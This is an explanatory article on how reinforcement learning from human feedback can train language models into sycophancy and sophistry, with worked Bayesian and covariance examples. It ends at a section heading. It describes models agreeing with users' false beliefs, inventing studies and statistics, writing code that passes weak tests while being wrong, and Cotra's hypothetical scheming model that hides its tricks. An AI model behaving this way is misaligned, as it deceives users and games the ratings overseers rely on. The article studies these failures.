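# Sycophancy and Sophistry: Two Ways Language Models Win Human Approval

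## How human approval is turned into a training signal

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants adjust them partly by asking people which answers they prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People sometimes prefer false answers, and sycophancy and sophistry are two ways a model can win their approval for one. A sycophantic answer fits a false view the person already holds, while a sophistic answer makes a false claim convincing whatever the person believed beforehand.

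*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis in a list of 266 misconceptions. Suppose a user writes that he is fairly sure his knuckle-cracking is giving him arthritis, and the model agrees that it probably is. He clicks the thumbs-up because the reply confirms what he thought. Another user, who has no opinion, asks whether the habit is harmful. The model gives her the same false answer, but adds an explanation of how the cartilage wears down and cites an invented twenty-year study of hand X-rays. She finds this persuasive and also clicks the thumbs-up. The first user already held the false belief and the second got it from the model, but the two cases look the same in a log that records only clicks, and so would a correct answer that somebody liked.

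### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually starts from a model that has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate written examples of good answers. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

Developers begin by collecting comparisons, in which a person sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a real pair as its running example. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other, GPT-4, answers that as of its last update it is Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that positions change and a recent source is worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. Comparisons are popular because picking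 the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

A comparison shows which of two answers a person preferred, but not how good either one is, and both may be wrong. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer is often incorrect.

Asking a person about every answer the policy writes during training would cost far too much. So developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will choose (some papers call it a preference model). It is typically a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that returns a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score it gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two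 scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing, and no point on the scale means "true". If raters reliably choose accurate answers, the score will track accuracy. The formula does not separate good reasons for a choice from bad ones, so the score will also track agreement with the user or an authoritative tone if raters lean towards those.

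Next comes the reinforcement learning itself. The policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly one called proximal policy optimization, or PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity that developers maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

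where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The left-hand term is the average score. The other is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from its starting point; $\tau$ sets how heavily that counts. Liu and colleagues give the reason for it: the reward model is imperfect, and a policy free to drift may exploit its weaknesses without getting any better. The penalty limits how far the policy travels, but if the reward model favours the wrong thing, the policy still travels towards the wrong thing, only less far. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the same objective with the inverse of $\tau$ and treat that number as *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard training pushes the policy towards high scores.

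A reward model can also select answers without further training of the policy. In *best-of-N* sampling, the policy generates N answers to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N means more optimization pressure. Choosing the better of two answers applies little pressure, while Sharma and colleagues went as far as choosing from 4,096. The method is useful for research because the policy stays fixed, so any change in the selected answers comes from how the reward model scores them.

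Lambert describes RLHF as now just one component of the training that follows a model's initial training. The others include imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, for instance of a mathematical result, replaces human judgment. Much of what people ask assistants for, such as advice or the reading of a long document, has no automatic check. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons (direct preference optimization is the best-known version), but the policy still learns from what people chose.

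### Correctness, human ratings and the training score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The true reward, $R^*$, is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the rating a person gives in practice, with limited time and attention. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the score used to train the policy, an automatic proxy for the human rating.

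Their programming task shows how the three rewards can differ. A model writes a Python program to solve a problem, and $R^*$ is 1 if the program passes every test supplied with the problem, about 34 on average. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of a student with programming experience, who has ten minutes and may write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. So Wen and colleagues approximated the students' approval by setting $R^{\text{train}}$ to 1 whenever a program passed the two simplest supplied tests. This proxy correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63) and more strongly than actual correctness correlated with them (0.49).

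Some invented numbers show how approval can rise while correctness stands still. Let a model answer 100 questions and get 50 right. Raters approve 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so approval is 65%. After training, the model still gets 50 right, and raters still approve 45 of those, but they now approve 35 of the wrong ones. Approval has gone up to 80% and the model knows nothing it did not know before. In general, if $c$ is the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that raters approve, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they approve, then

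$$\text{approval} = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

and training can raise the total by raising any of the three. Developers want a higher $c$. They may get a higher $f$, which researchers call the *false positive rate*: in the invented case it went from 40% to 70%. A developer who looks only at approval cannot tell which of the two has happened.

Some gaps between these rewards are easy for people to see. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier summarization model trained on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, which produced high-scoring summaries that were barely readable. Such a policy exploits the proxy, but anyone who reads the output can see that it is bad and reject it. The worrying flaws are those the reward model has learned from people. If rhetoric sways raters, the reward model will learn from their choices to score rhetoric highly, and the policy will learn to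 produce rhetoric that sways the raters too. Wen and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis and report that their experiments support it, though those experiments have since been seriously challenged.

### Who the rater is, and what the rater can see

The rater may be the user who asked the question. Many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or occasionally show two answers side by side. Some companies train on these clicks, while others only use them to evaluate their models. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, relies entirely on ratings from visitors, who type their own prompts and choose between the answers of two unnamed models. Users know their own views better than anyone else does, but they often don't know the answer to their question. Wen and colleagues suggest that such raters may spend about a minute on a judgment.

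The other large group is paid annotators, who according to Lambert now generate the preference data for the most popular models. An annotator who did not write the prompt has no personal attachment to the view expressed in it, but can usually see what that view is. In one experiment by Sharma and colleagues, crowd-workers read someone else's mistaken statement and two replies, one agreeing with it and one correcting it, and chose the better reply. They were told not to check facts elsewhere and given almost no other instructions.

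For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues gave raters a question, two possible answers, the model's choice with its argument, and the passage that the question was about. The raters saw no user's opinion that they could side with. They could in principle check everything, but they had three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read that much. One rater accepted a wrong answer about the funding of open-access journals, commenting that the statistics in the argument supported it. Wen and colleagues say that the model had made the evidence up.

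So a rater can have the user's stated view without having time to check a source, or the reverse. This matters for a question that Lambert credits to John Schulman, the lead author of the paper that introduced PPO, about whether someone other than the prompt's writer should judge the answers, to avoid sycophancy. Separating the roles is awkward in a long conversation, because someone has to keep writing the next message while a stranger makes each choice. It would also remove only the rater's own attachment to the view, since the view would still be visible in the prompt. And it seems to offer no protection against an invented study, which can also fool a rater who didn't write the prompt.

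During reinforcement learning, most judgments come from the reward model rather than people. It receives the text of the prompt and the answer, including anything the user has said about their beliefs, and returns a number. It cannot look up a source that is missing from that text. Developers also prompt language models to compare answers, and a reward model can learn from these AI judges' comparisons. The reward model for Claude 2, an assistant that Anthropic released in 2023, drew on human judgments for helpfulness and AI judgments for harmlessness. An AI judge can read a long passage quickly and without tiring, but it has often been trained on human approval itself, so it may well share some of the raters' leanings.

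### No intention to deceive is needed

Neither sycophancy nor sophistry requires a model to know the truth and hide it, although words like "mislead" and "convince" suggest that it does. In the idealized version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training reweights the answers the starting model might already have given, making high-scoring answers more common and low-scoring ones rarer. The calculation contains no term for what the model believes or wants. If agreeable answers or answers with impressive-looking citations score well, they become more common.

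Wen and colleagues use "unintended" sophistry to mean sophistry that the developers did not intend. The term distinguishes their case from experiments in which researchers produce misleading behaviour on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive or by training it on malicious examples.

The idea that started much of this research did involve motives. In September 2021 Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge the candidates only by how they behave in a trial. Some are "Saints" who want to help and some are "Schemers" with plans of their own. Others are "Sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. All three can pass the trial.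 Training on human evaluations is similar, Cotra argued, because it selects for behaviour that evaluators like and does not settle what produces that behaviour. One possible outcome is a model that pursues human approval for its own sake. Such a model might steer customers into a Ponzi scheme because the returns look excellent, and if evaluators later discovered the trick and marked it down, the model might become honest or might just get better at covering its tracks. (Cotra's "Sycophant" plainly does a good deal more than agree with people.)

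This was an argument from analogy, not an empirical finding, and Cotra also set out the replies to it. Optimists doubted that such models would have long-term goals and thought the characters in the analogy were too anthropomorphic. They also expected that rewarding honest answers where people can check them would tend to produce honesty elsewhere. The reweighting argument partly supports the optimists, since it explains approval-winning falsehoods without assuming that the model has a goal, but it doesn't make those falsehoods less worrying. When Sharma and colleagues took up Cotra's hypothesis two years later, they left aside the question of motives and measured how assistants answer people who are wrong and which answers raters prefer.

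## Two ways a false answer can win approval

Sycophancy is agreement with a view that should be corrected, while sophistry makes a false answer more convincing than the evidence warrants. Telling them apart requires knowing how likely the rater thought the answer was to be true before reading the reply, and how much the reply changed that estimate, neither of which is recorded in a log of clicks. A simple model of the rater keeps these two quantities separate, though its numbers are invented for illustration and real raters do not do this arithmetic in their heads.

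### A simple model of the rater

Anna and Ben are considering a question with only two possible answers, a false one (X) and a true one (Y). X could be that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Anna starts out thinking X is 70% likely, and Ben 20%. These starting estimates are their *priors*. As odds, they are 7 to 3 for Anna and 1 to 4 for Ben.

The reply may also contain an argument. Let $L$ be how strongly the argument seems to the rater to favour the answer. If $L = 6$, the rater thinks such evidence would be six times as likely to turn up if the answer were true as if it were false. A bare claim has $L = 1$. Bayes' rule then gives the rater's new estimate:

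$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times L$$

The rater approves if the answer now looks more than 50% likely, unless a check exposes the error. Wen and colleagues drew the line in the same place. Their raters reported confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. (They warn against reading those figures as true probabilities, because their bonus scheme discouraged people from choosing 50%.)

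Anna approves a bare "X", and Ben rejects it. If the model then shows Ben the twenty-year study of hand X-rays, and it looks to him like six-to-one evidence for X, his odds rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%, and he approves. But the model made the study up, so it was no evidence at all and $L$ should have been 1.

A sycophantic model would have told Ben Y rather than X, because he leans towards Y, which is true. The same habit gives Anna a false answer and Ben a correct one, so it does visible damage only when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues account for this by defining a policy's sycophancy as its average rate of agreement on prompts whose stated or implied view is false. They exclude mistakes the model would make even if the user had expressed no view.

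The fault in sophistry is that the argument looks stronger than it is, as in Ben's case. An honest argument can also change someone's mind. Suppose Anna starts at 30% for Y, and the model gives her an honest argument that favors Y by four to one. She ends at odds of 12 to 7, or about 63%. She approves, and the model has helped her.

Honest arguments don't always win, though. An honest argument worth two to one would leave Anna at 46% for Y, so she would reject the truth even though she had approved a falsehood that came with no evidence. In general, a rater who gives an answer prior probability $p$ will approve it only if $L$ is above $(1-p)/p$. For X, this threshold is 4 with Ben but only 0.43 with Anna, so she would approve X even if the reply admitted some evidence against it.

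A rater may still check the answer. If the rater finds the error with probability $d$, a false answer that has passed 50% wins approval with probability $1-d$. Suppose 30 out of 100 raters like Ben would look for the X-ray study and discover that it doesn't exist. The other 70 would approve. If the model instead attributes the study to an obscure out-of-print book and only 10 raters look for it, 90 would approve, though the argument looks no stronger. So sophistry can raise $L$ or lower $d$, and Wen and colleagues describe both. Invented statistics and selective quotation made wrong answers look better supported, while programs with tangled control flow made mistakes harder to spot.

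### Agreement and persuasion together

A false answer can agree with the rater, carry an argument that looks better than it is, do both, or do neither.

| | Bare "X" | "X" with a worthless argument that looks worth six to one |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna leans towards X (70%)** | Sycophancy: she stays at 70% and approves | Both: she rises to 93% and approves |
| **Ben leans against X (20%)** | Plain error: he stays at 20% and rejects it | Sophistry: he rises to 60% and approves |

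On a yes-or-no rating, the argument gains nothing from Anna, who would have approved anyway, but it makes her much harder to correct. The honest four-to-one argument that would have won her over when she was 70% sure of the false answer now leaves her only 22% sure of Y. A model also can't tell exactly how sure a user is, so an argument may still help it win approval from users who are less convinced than they sound.

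Some behaviour that researchers classify as sycophancy belongs in Anna's right-hand cell. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists "certainty matching", in which a response expresses more or less confidence than the evidence warrants, to match how certain the user seems. When the user is confidently wrong, such a response both agrees with them and overstates the evidence.

Using the word "sycophancy" in the table also assumes that the model said X *because* Anna leaned that way, which the table can't show. A model that tells everyone X out of ignorance would give her the same reply. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) addresses this with three conditions: the user gives a cue, the response moves towards it, and the response loses epistemic integrity as a result. To show that a response moved, we have to compare it with what the model would have written without the cue.

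### How to tell which one happened

The most direct comparison is to ask the same question with the user's view reversed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether movies are getting longer "or is it just me?", and then asks whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to agree both times. *PARROT* (2025), a paper on a sycophancy benchmark, summarizes earlier tests in which 11 models also often endorsed incompatible moral claims.

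Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn the reversal into a score. They append a nudge to a prompt, such as "It's certainly A", and compare the result with the opposite nudge, "It's certainly not A". Everything else in the prompt stays the same. The score is

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(A \mid \text{nudge towards } A) + \tau}{P(A \mid \text{nudge away from } A) + \tau}$$

where each $P$ is the share of prompts on which the model answers A and $\tau$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A model that chose A 60% of the time after a nudge towards it and 30% of the time after a nudge away would score 0.30. Zero means that the nudge made no difference, and a negative score means that the model tended to go against the user.

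They tested six models on 500 prompts from each of three sources: moral disputes from Reddit, pairs of answers to compare, and contentious yes-or-no questions. Scores were mostly positive. On the moral disputes, the averages ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. This means that Sonnet gave an answer roughly 1.3 times as often when the user favoured it, and Mistral roughly 3.3 times as often. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly negative on the contentious questions, mainly because it went against users who sounded certain.

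Mistral averaged 1.35 on the answer comparisons, but one of its conditions reached 5.97, which means the model almost never chose A after the nudge away from it. That effect is striking, but the size of the score depends heavily on the choice of $\tau$. With $\tau$ at one in a million, the highest possible score is about 6.

This measure needs no answer key, so it can be used on questions of taste or morality, but it cannot show whether an answer was false. Bhalla and Gligorić also limited the models to a single token of output, so the measure would not detect omissions or misplaced confidence. It does not detect sophistry either, since a model that gave every user the same false answer with the same invented study would score zero.

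Researchers can also hide the user's view. If the model told Anna X but now answers Y, her view changed its answer. If it still answers X, it may be ignorant, or it may have learned that users approve of X whatever their own views. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) use a version of this test as a filter in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, analyzing only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. If the model can work out that 18 − 12 is 6 but agrees with a user who says 5, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason. Hiding a view completely is difficult because the wording of a question can reveal it. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, a user asks why "so-called experts" lie about climate change.

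To detect sophistry, a researcher has to vary what raters see, showing some the bare claim and others the claim with its argument. If raters approve the claim only when they see the argument, the argument persuaded them. An honest argument would also have raised their approval, so somebody with enough time and knowledge still has to judge whether the argument was sound.

More time, or access to the source, can help with that. Suppose Anna and Ben have both read about the X-ray study and then learn that it doesn't exist. Ben's confidence in the answer falls from 60% back to 20%, and he withdraws his approval. Anna's falls from 93% to 70%, and she still approves because she never needed the study to be convinced. A source that settles the question, such as a reliable review of the research on knuckles, should convince both of them that the answer is false. A drop in approval after that kind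 of check shows that the error could be found, but not how the answer had won their approval.

### Cases that fit awkwardly

A skilled argument for what somebody already believes can mislead without containing a false statement. Batista and Griffiths studied this with a classic psychology puzzle, in which they showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". If a chatbot then offers 8-10-12, it has given a true example of the rule, but the example also fits the guess.

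The trouble comes from how the chatbot chose the example. If it had drawn 8-10-12 at random from all sequences that obey the rule, the example would be real evidence for "increases by two", since few random sequences of even numbers look like that. But if it picked the sequence to fit the guess, the sequence would have appeared whether or not the guess was right, so it is no evidence for the guess. A user who mistakes it for a random draw will think $L$ is well above 1. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, the probability of each hypothesis does not change, even though each user becomes more confident in their own hypothesis. This is Anna's right-hand cell in the table, where the model fits its evidence to her belief and the evidence looks stronger than it is.

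In their experiment, 557 participants talked with a version of GPT-5.1 over three rounds. When the researchers had told the chatbot to confirm people's guesses, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 29.5% when it offered even-number sequences from a random list. When the chatbot had no instructions about which sequences to offer, 5.9% found the rule, so the ordinary chatbot did no better than the one told to confirm. The comparison with random examples is the convincing one, because when the chatbot deliberately contradicted people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule, which was not significantly better than when it confirmed them.

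Praise raises a different problem, because the rater model of Anna and Ben covers only some of it. "Your business plan is sound" makes a claim that may be false and that the user probably hopes is true, so the model applies. "You are brilliant" barely makes a claim. It may well win a thumbs-up because it is pleasant, but the model has no term for pleasantness. Some researchers call this sycophancy too, though it is not agreement with a false view.

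Vennemeyer and colleagues found that language models also represent praise and agreement separately internally. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations over examples with the behaviour and over examples without it, then took the difference to get a direction. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to the one for agreeing with a false claim. Adding either direction to the activations increased that behaviour and left the other mostly unchanged. Agreement with true claims also had a separate direction, but only from the middle layers of the network onwards. Much of this evidence comes from sums and simple facts, with praise inserted by the researchers, but the pattern held across several model families.

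A pleasant manner can also accompany real disagreement. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 616 people in Britain, most of whom had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. When the researchers told the model to hold one of those positions, people's opinions moved towards it. Nearly every conversation contained what they call social sycophancy, which includes softening a disagreement until it is barely noticeable. Social sycophancy was not associated with opinion change, but it did affect how people experienced the conversation. This fits the idea that people are persuaded by what a model says and pleased by its manner, but the evidence is weak because the study had very few conversations without social sycophancy for comparison.

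Code raises the opposite problem, since a program may contain no argument at all. Wen and colleagues report wrong programs that passed every test their raters wrote. Passing a few tests is normally decent evidence that a program works, but it stops being good evidence once training has favoured programs that pass simple tests whether or not they work. The rater still gives a pass the same weight as before, so $L$ is too high, and the usual check no longer finds the error. This counts as sophistry even when the program contains no argument.

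### When giving way to the user is reasonable

A user's opinion is sometimes worth listening to, so a model that moves towards it may be learning something. Bhalla and Gligorić argue that their nudges rule this out, because "It's certainly A" contains no facts and no argument. Their argument is mostly persuasive, but on many subjects a confident person is right more often than chance, so a sensible listener might move a little towards that person's answer.

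How far a model shifts its answer when a user disagrees should depend on how sure it was. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions up to 100 times each and treated variation in the answers as uncertainty. A simulated user then pushed for a new option, which was always wrong. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave way 7% of the time when its earlier answers had all been identical and 77% of the time when they had varied. Guo and colleagues use the term "pure sycophancy" only for giving way despite identical earlier answers, and conclude that the usual measures overestimate it.

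On medical diagnosis, the seven models gave way 29.0% of the time when their answers had been identical, only slightly less than the 31.3% overall. Identical answers are an imperfect sign of knowledge, since a model can make the same mistake a hundred times.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, deal with reasonable updating more directly. They treat an opinion as evidence and ask how much *extra* weight the model gives it when it comes from the user. The model estimates the probability of an outcome, for instance of a negotiation, in three versions of a prompt. The first mentions nobody's opinion, the second says that a person with a common first name believes the outcome will happen, and the third says that the user believes it. They measure each shift in the estimate as the change in log odds.

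For GPT-4o-mini, the shift from no opinion to the user's opinion was 0.398. The stranger's opinion alone produced 0.323 of that, and the user's opinion added 0.075. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole shift to sycophancy, even though about four fifths of it also appeared with the stranger's opinion. By contrast, the stranger's opinion shifted Llama 3.2 3B by −0.079, slightly away from that opinion. Switching to the user's opinion shifted it by 0.624, which nearly doubles the odds if the logarithms are natural.

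The stranger is a useful but imperfect control. Atwell and colleagues point out that a user who mentions only one person's opinion may be hinting that they share it, in which case some of the 0.323 is sycophancy. Sometimes what the user says also deserves more weight than what a stranger says, such as when users describe their own symptoms.

BASIL also applies Bayes' rule to the model in the way that the example above applied it to Anna and Ben. Suppose a model says that an outcome is 40% likely, and that a certain piece of evidence would turn up 60% of the time if the outcome were coming and 30% of the time if not. By its own figures, seeing the evidence should take it to

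$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 57\%$$

If a model gives a probability of 57% without hearing the user's opinion and 75% once the user says "I believe it will happen", it has overshot by 18 points. But the same remark might push a model with a cautious estimate of 45% to exactly 57%, removing its error for a bad reason.

This seems to happen quite often. Over all the tasks, learning the user's opinion reduced GPT-4o-mini's average error by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the researchers asked for a single estimate, and by 0.096 when they took five samples. A fall in error therefore doesn't prove that a model resisted the user. The benchmark also uses only the original evidence, so a model could be marked down for sensibly giving weight to a well-informed user's opinion.

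## How optimization strengthens whatever raters reward

Sycophancy and sophistry influence raters differently, but training may strengthen both in the same way. Shapira and colleagues prove a formula for how much more common a trait becomes when developers optimize a policy against a reward model, and use it to explain agreement with false views. Their proof works for any trait, so the formula should also cover false answers that come with convincing evidence, though they don't draw this inference themselves. The formula takes the rewards as given, so it doesn't explain why raters reward either trait, and they may reward agreement and convincing falsehoods for different reasons.

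### The covariance formula

If the policy could take any shape at all, the one that maximizes the RLHF objective for a prompt $x$ would be

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

As before, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\beta$ is the optimization pressure, $1/\tau$. Optimization multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{\beta r}$, so at $\beta = 1$ one extra point of reward multiplies that product by about 2.7. Dividing by $Z$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting policy's answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

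Now pick a trait, and let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. Theorem 1 gives the change in how often the trait appears:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is the average of $g \cdot e^{\beta r}$ minus the product of the averages of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$, all taken over the starting policy's answers. It is positive when answers with the trait carry more weight than answers without it. The proof is that the new frequency equals the average of $g \cdot e^{\beta r}$ divided by $Z$, and subtracting the old frequency leaves the covariance divided by $Z$.

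A trait can therefore spread without causing the high scores, as long as it appears more often in answers that score well. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the same kind of law for a single training update. Biologists know this law as the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average value changes from one generation to the next.

### Agreement on one prompt, invented evidence on another

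Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time with the man who writes that he is fairly sure his knuckle-cracking is giving him arthritis, and corrects him the other 70%. Suppose also that the reward model scores agreement 1 and correction 0. (All numbers in this example are invented.) At $\beta = 1$, the weight on agreement grows to $0.3 \times 2.72 = 0.82$, while the weight on correction stays at 0.7. The total is 1.52, so the trained model agrees with him $0.82/1.52 = 54\%$ of the time.

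For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{change} = \frac{p_1\, p_0\, (m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the starting shares of answers with and without the trait, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ within each group. For the man with the arthritis worry this is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 1.72 / 1.52 = 0.24$, which takes 30% to 54%. The sign depends only on which group has the larger average weight.

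The product $p_1 p_0$ is close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge hardly becomes more sycophantic. This holds under moderate optimization but not under strong optimization. A model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time agrees only 2.7% of the time at $\beta = 1$, but with the same rewards it would agree 60% of the time at $\beta = 5$.

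If the woman has no opinion and asks whether the habit is harmful, the model has no view to agree with, but some answers can still be more convincing than others.

| Answer | Reward | Start | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 60% | 61% | 43% |
| Plainly wrong | 0 | 30% | 11% | 3% |
| Wrong, with invented evidence | 2 | 10% | 28% | 54% |

At $\beta = 1$, the model's accuracy rises from 60% to 61%, a change a developer would hardly notice. But the share of its wrong answers that contain invented evidence rises from 25% to 71%. If raters approve everything except the plainly wrong answers, approval rises from 70% to 89%.

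Under weak pressure, the change in any trait is roughly $\beta$ times its covariance with the plain reward $r$. Theorem 2 guarantees that if this covariance, averaged over prompts, is positive, the trait becomes more common for every $\beta$ up to some limit. In the woman's case, the covariance is 0.12 for correct answers, 0.12 for answers with invented evidence and −0.24 for plain errors. So correct answers and answers with invented evidence at first gain equally, at the expense of plain errors. Correctness peaks at 63% when $\beta$ is about 0.55, after which answers with invented evidence start to displace correct ones. This pattern is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it in practice, using a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality.

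The example makes the strong assumption that invented evidence scores higher than the truth. If raters instead can't tell the two apart, both score 1. At $\beta = 1$, correctness then rises to 74%, and correct answers still outnumber convincing falsehoods by six to one, as they did at the start. But the convincing share of wrong answers nearly doubles, from 25% to 48%, because training has removed many of the errors that raters could see and left the others. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, points to emerging evidence of this pattern, in which a model becomes more capable while its remaining errors become harder to detect. A rise in the false positive rate therefore doesn't prove that a model has become worse or that raters preferred falsehoods to the truth.

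### Picking the best of N answers

Theorem 3 gives the equivalent result for best-of-N sampling:

$$\text{change} = N\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than this one. With $N = 16$, the top-scoring answer has a weight of 16 and an answer in the middle of the ranking has a weight of about 0.0005. Unlike Theorem 1, this describes the actual procedure exactly, apart from ties.

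Only the ranking of answers matters here, so in the woman's case an invented study gains as much from scoring slightly above the truth as from scoring far above it. Drawing 2 answers and keeping the higher-scoring one raises correctness from 60% to 72%, since most of the rejected answers are plain errors. Correctness falls to 65% with 4 draws and 19% with 16, because at least one of the 16 answers will probably contain invented evidence. If every agreeing answer outranks every correction, the man worried about arthritis hears agreement 51% of the time with 2 draws and 76% with 4.

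### Agreement needs raters who favour it

The reward model in the man's case scored agreement one point higher than correction, and it must have learned that from somewhere. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to what they call mixed pairs, comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user's false view and one that corrects it. For each such pair, take the probability $P$ that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, convert it to log odds, and average over the pairs:

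$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ agrees and $y_0$ corrects. This is the mixed-pair bias. By Theorem 4, if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement exactly when $B$ is positive. The proof shows that the reward gap and $B$ are in fact equal. So a one-point lead is what a reward model would learn from raters who choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time.

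Weak optimization can make a model less sycophantic even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% grovel and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all mixed pairs, but the log odds for the groveling answers are negative enough to bring $B$ to about −0.09, so weak optimization would reduce this model's sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible at any average win rate below 100%.

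Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and Theorem 5 allows for this. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error in predicting mixed-pair choices, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\text{reward gap} \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the theorem guarantees a gap in favour of agreement only when $B$ exceeds 0.22, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 55.5% of the time. Shapira and colleagues show that some margin is necessary by constructing a set of four answers where $B$ is 0.316 and the best-fitting reward model still scores agreement slightly lower.

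Even a positive gap guarantees more agreement only under weak pressure. Suppose the man's model scores every agreeing answer 1 and most corrections 0, but one correction in twenty is so well put that it scores 3. Agreement rises from 30% to 37% at $\beta = 1$, then falls to 13% at $\beta = 2$ because the policy increasingly favors the few excellent corrections. Rare agreeing answers with very high scores could cause the opposite reversal. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the extreme case of heavy-tailed errors in the reward, where huge errors are not vanishingly rare. A policy can then get unlimited reward while being no more useful than the model it started from, despite the penalty for moving away from that model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so this result is more a warning about future reward signals than a description of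 current ones.

Shapira and colleagues found a reward gap favouring agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts that contained a false view. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes the pressure towards agreement in preference data as localized, varying with whether the user's claim is valid.

### Convincing falsehoods need errors that raters cannot see

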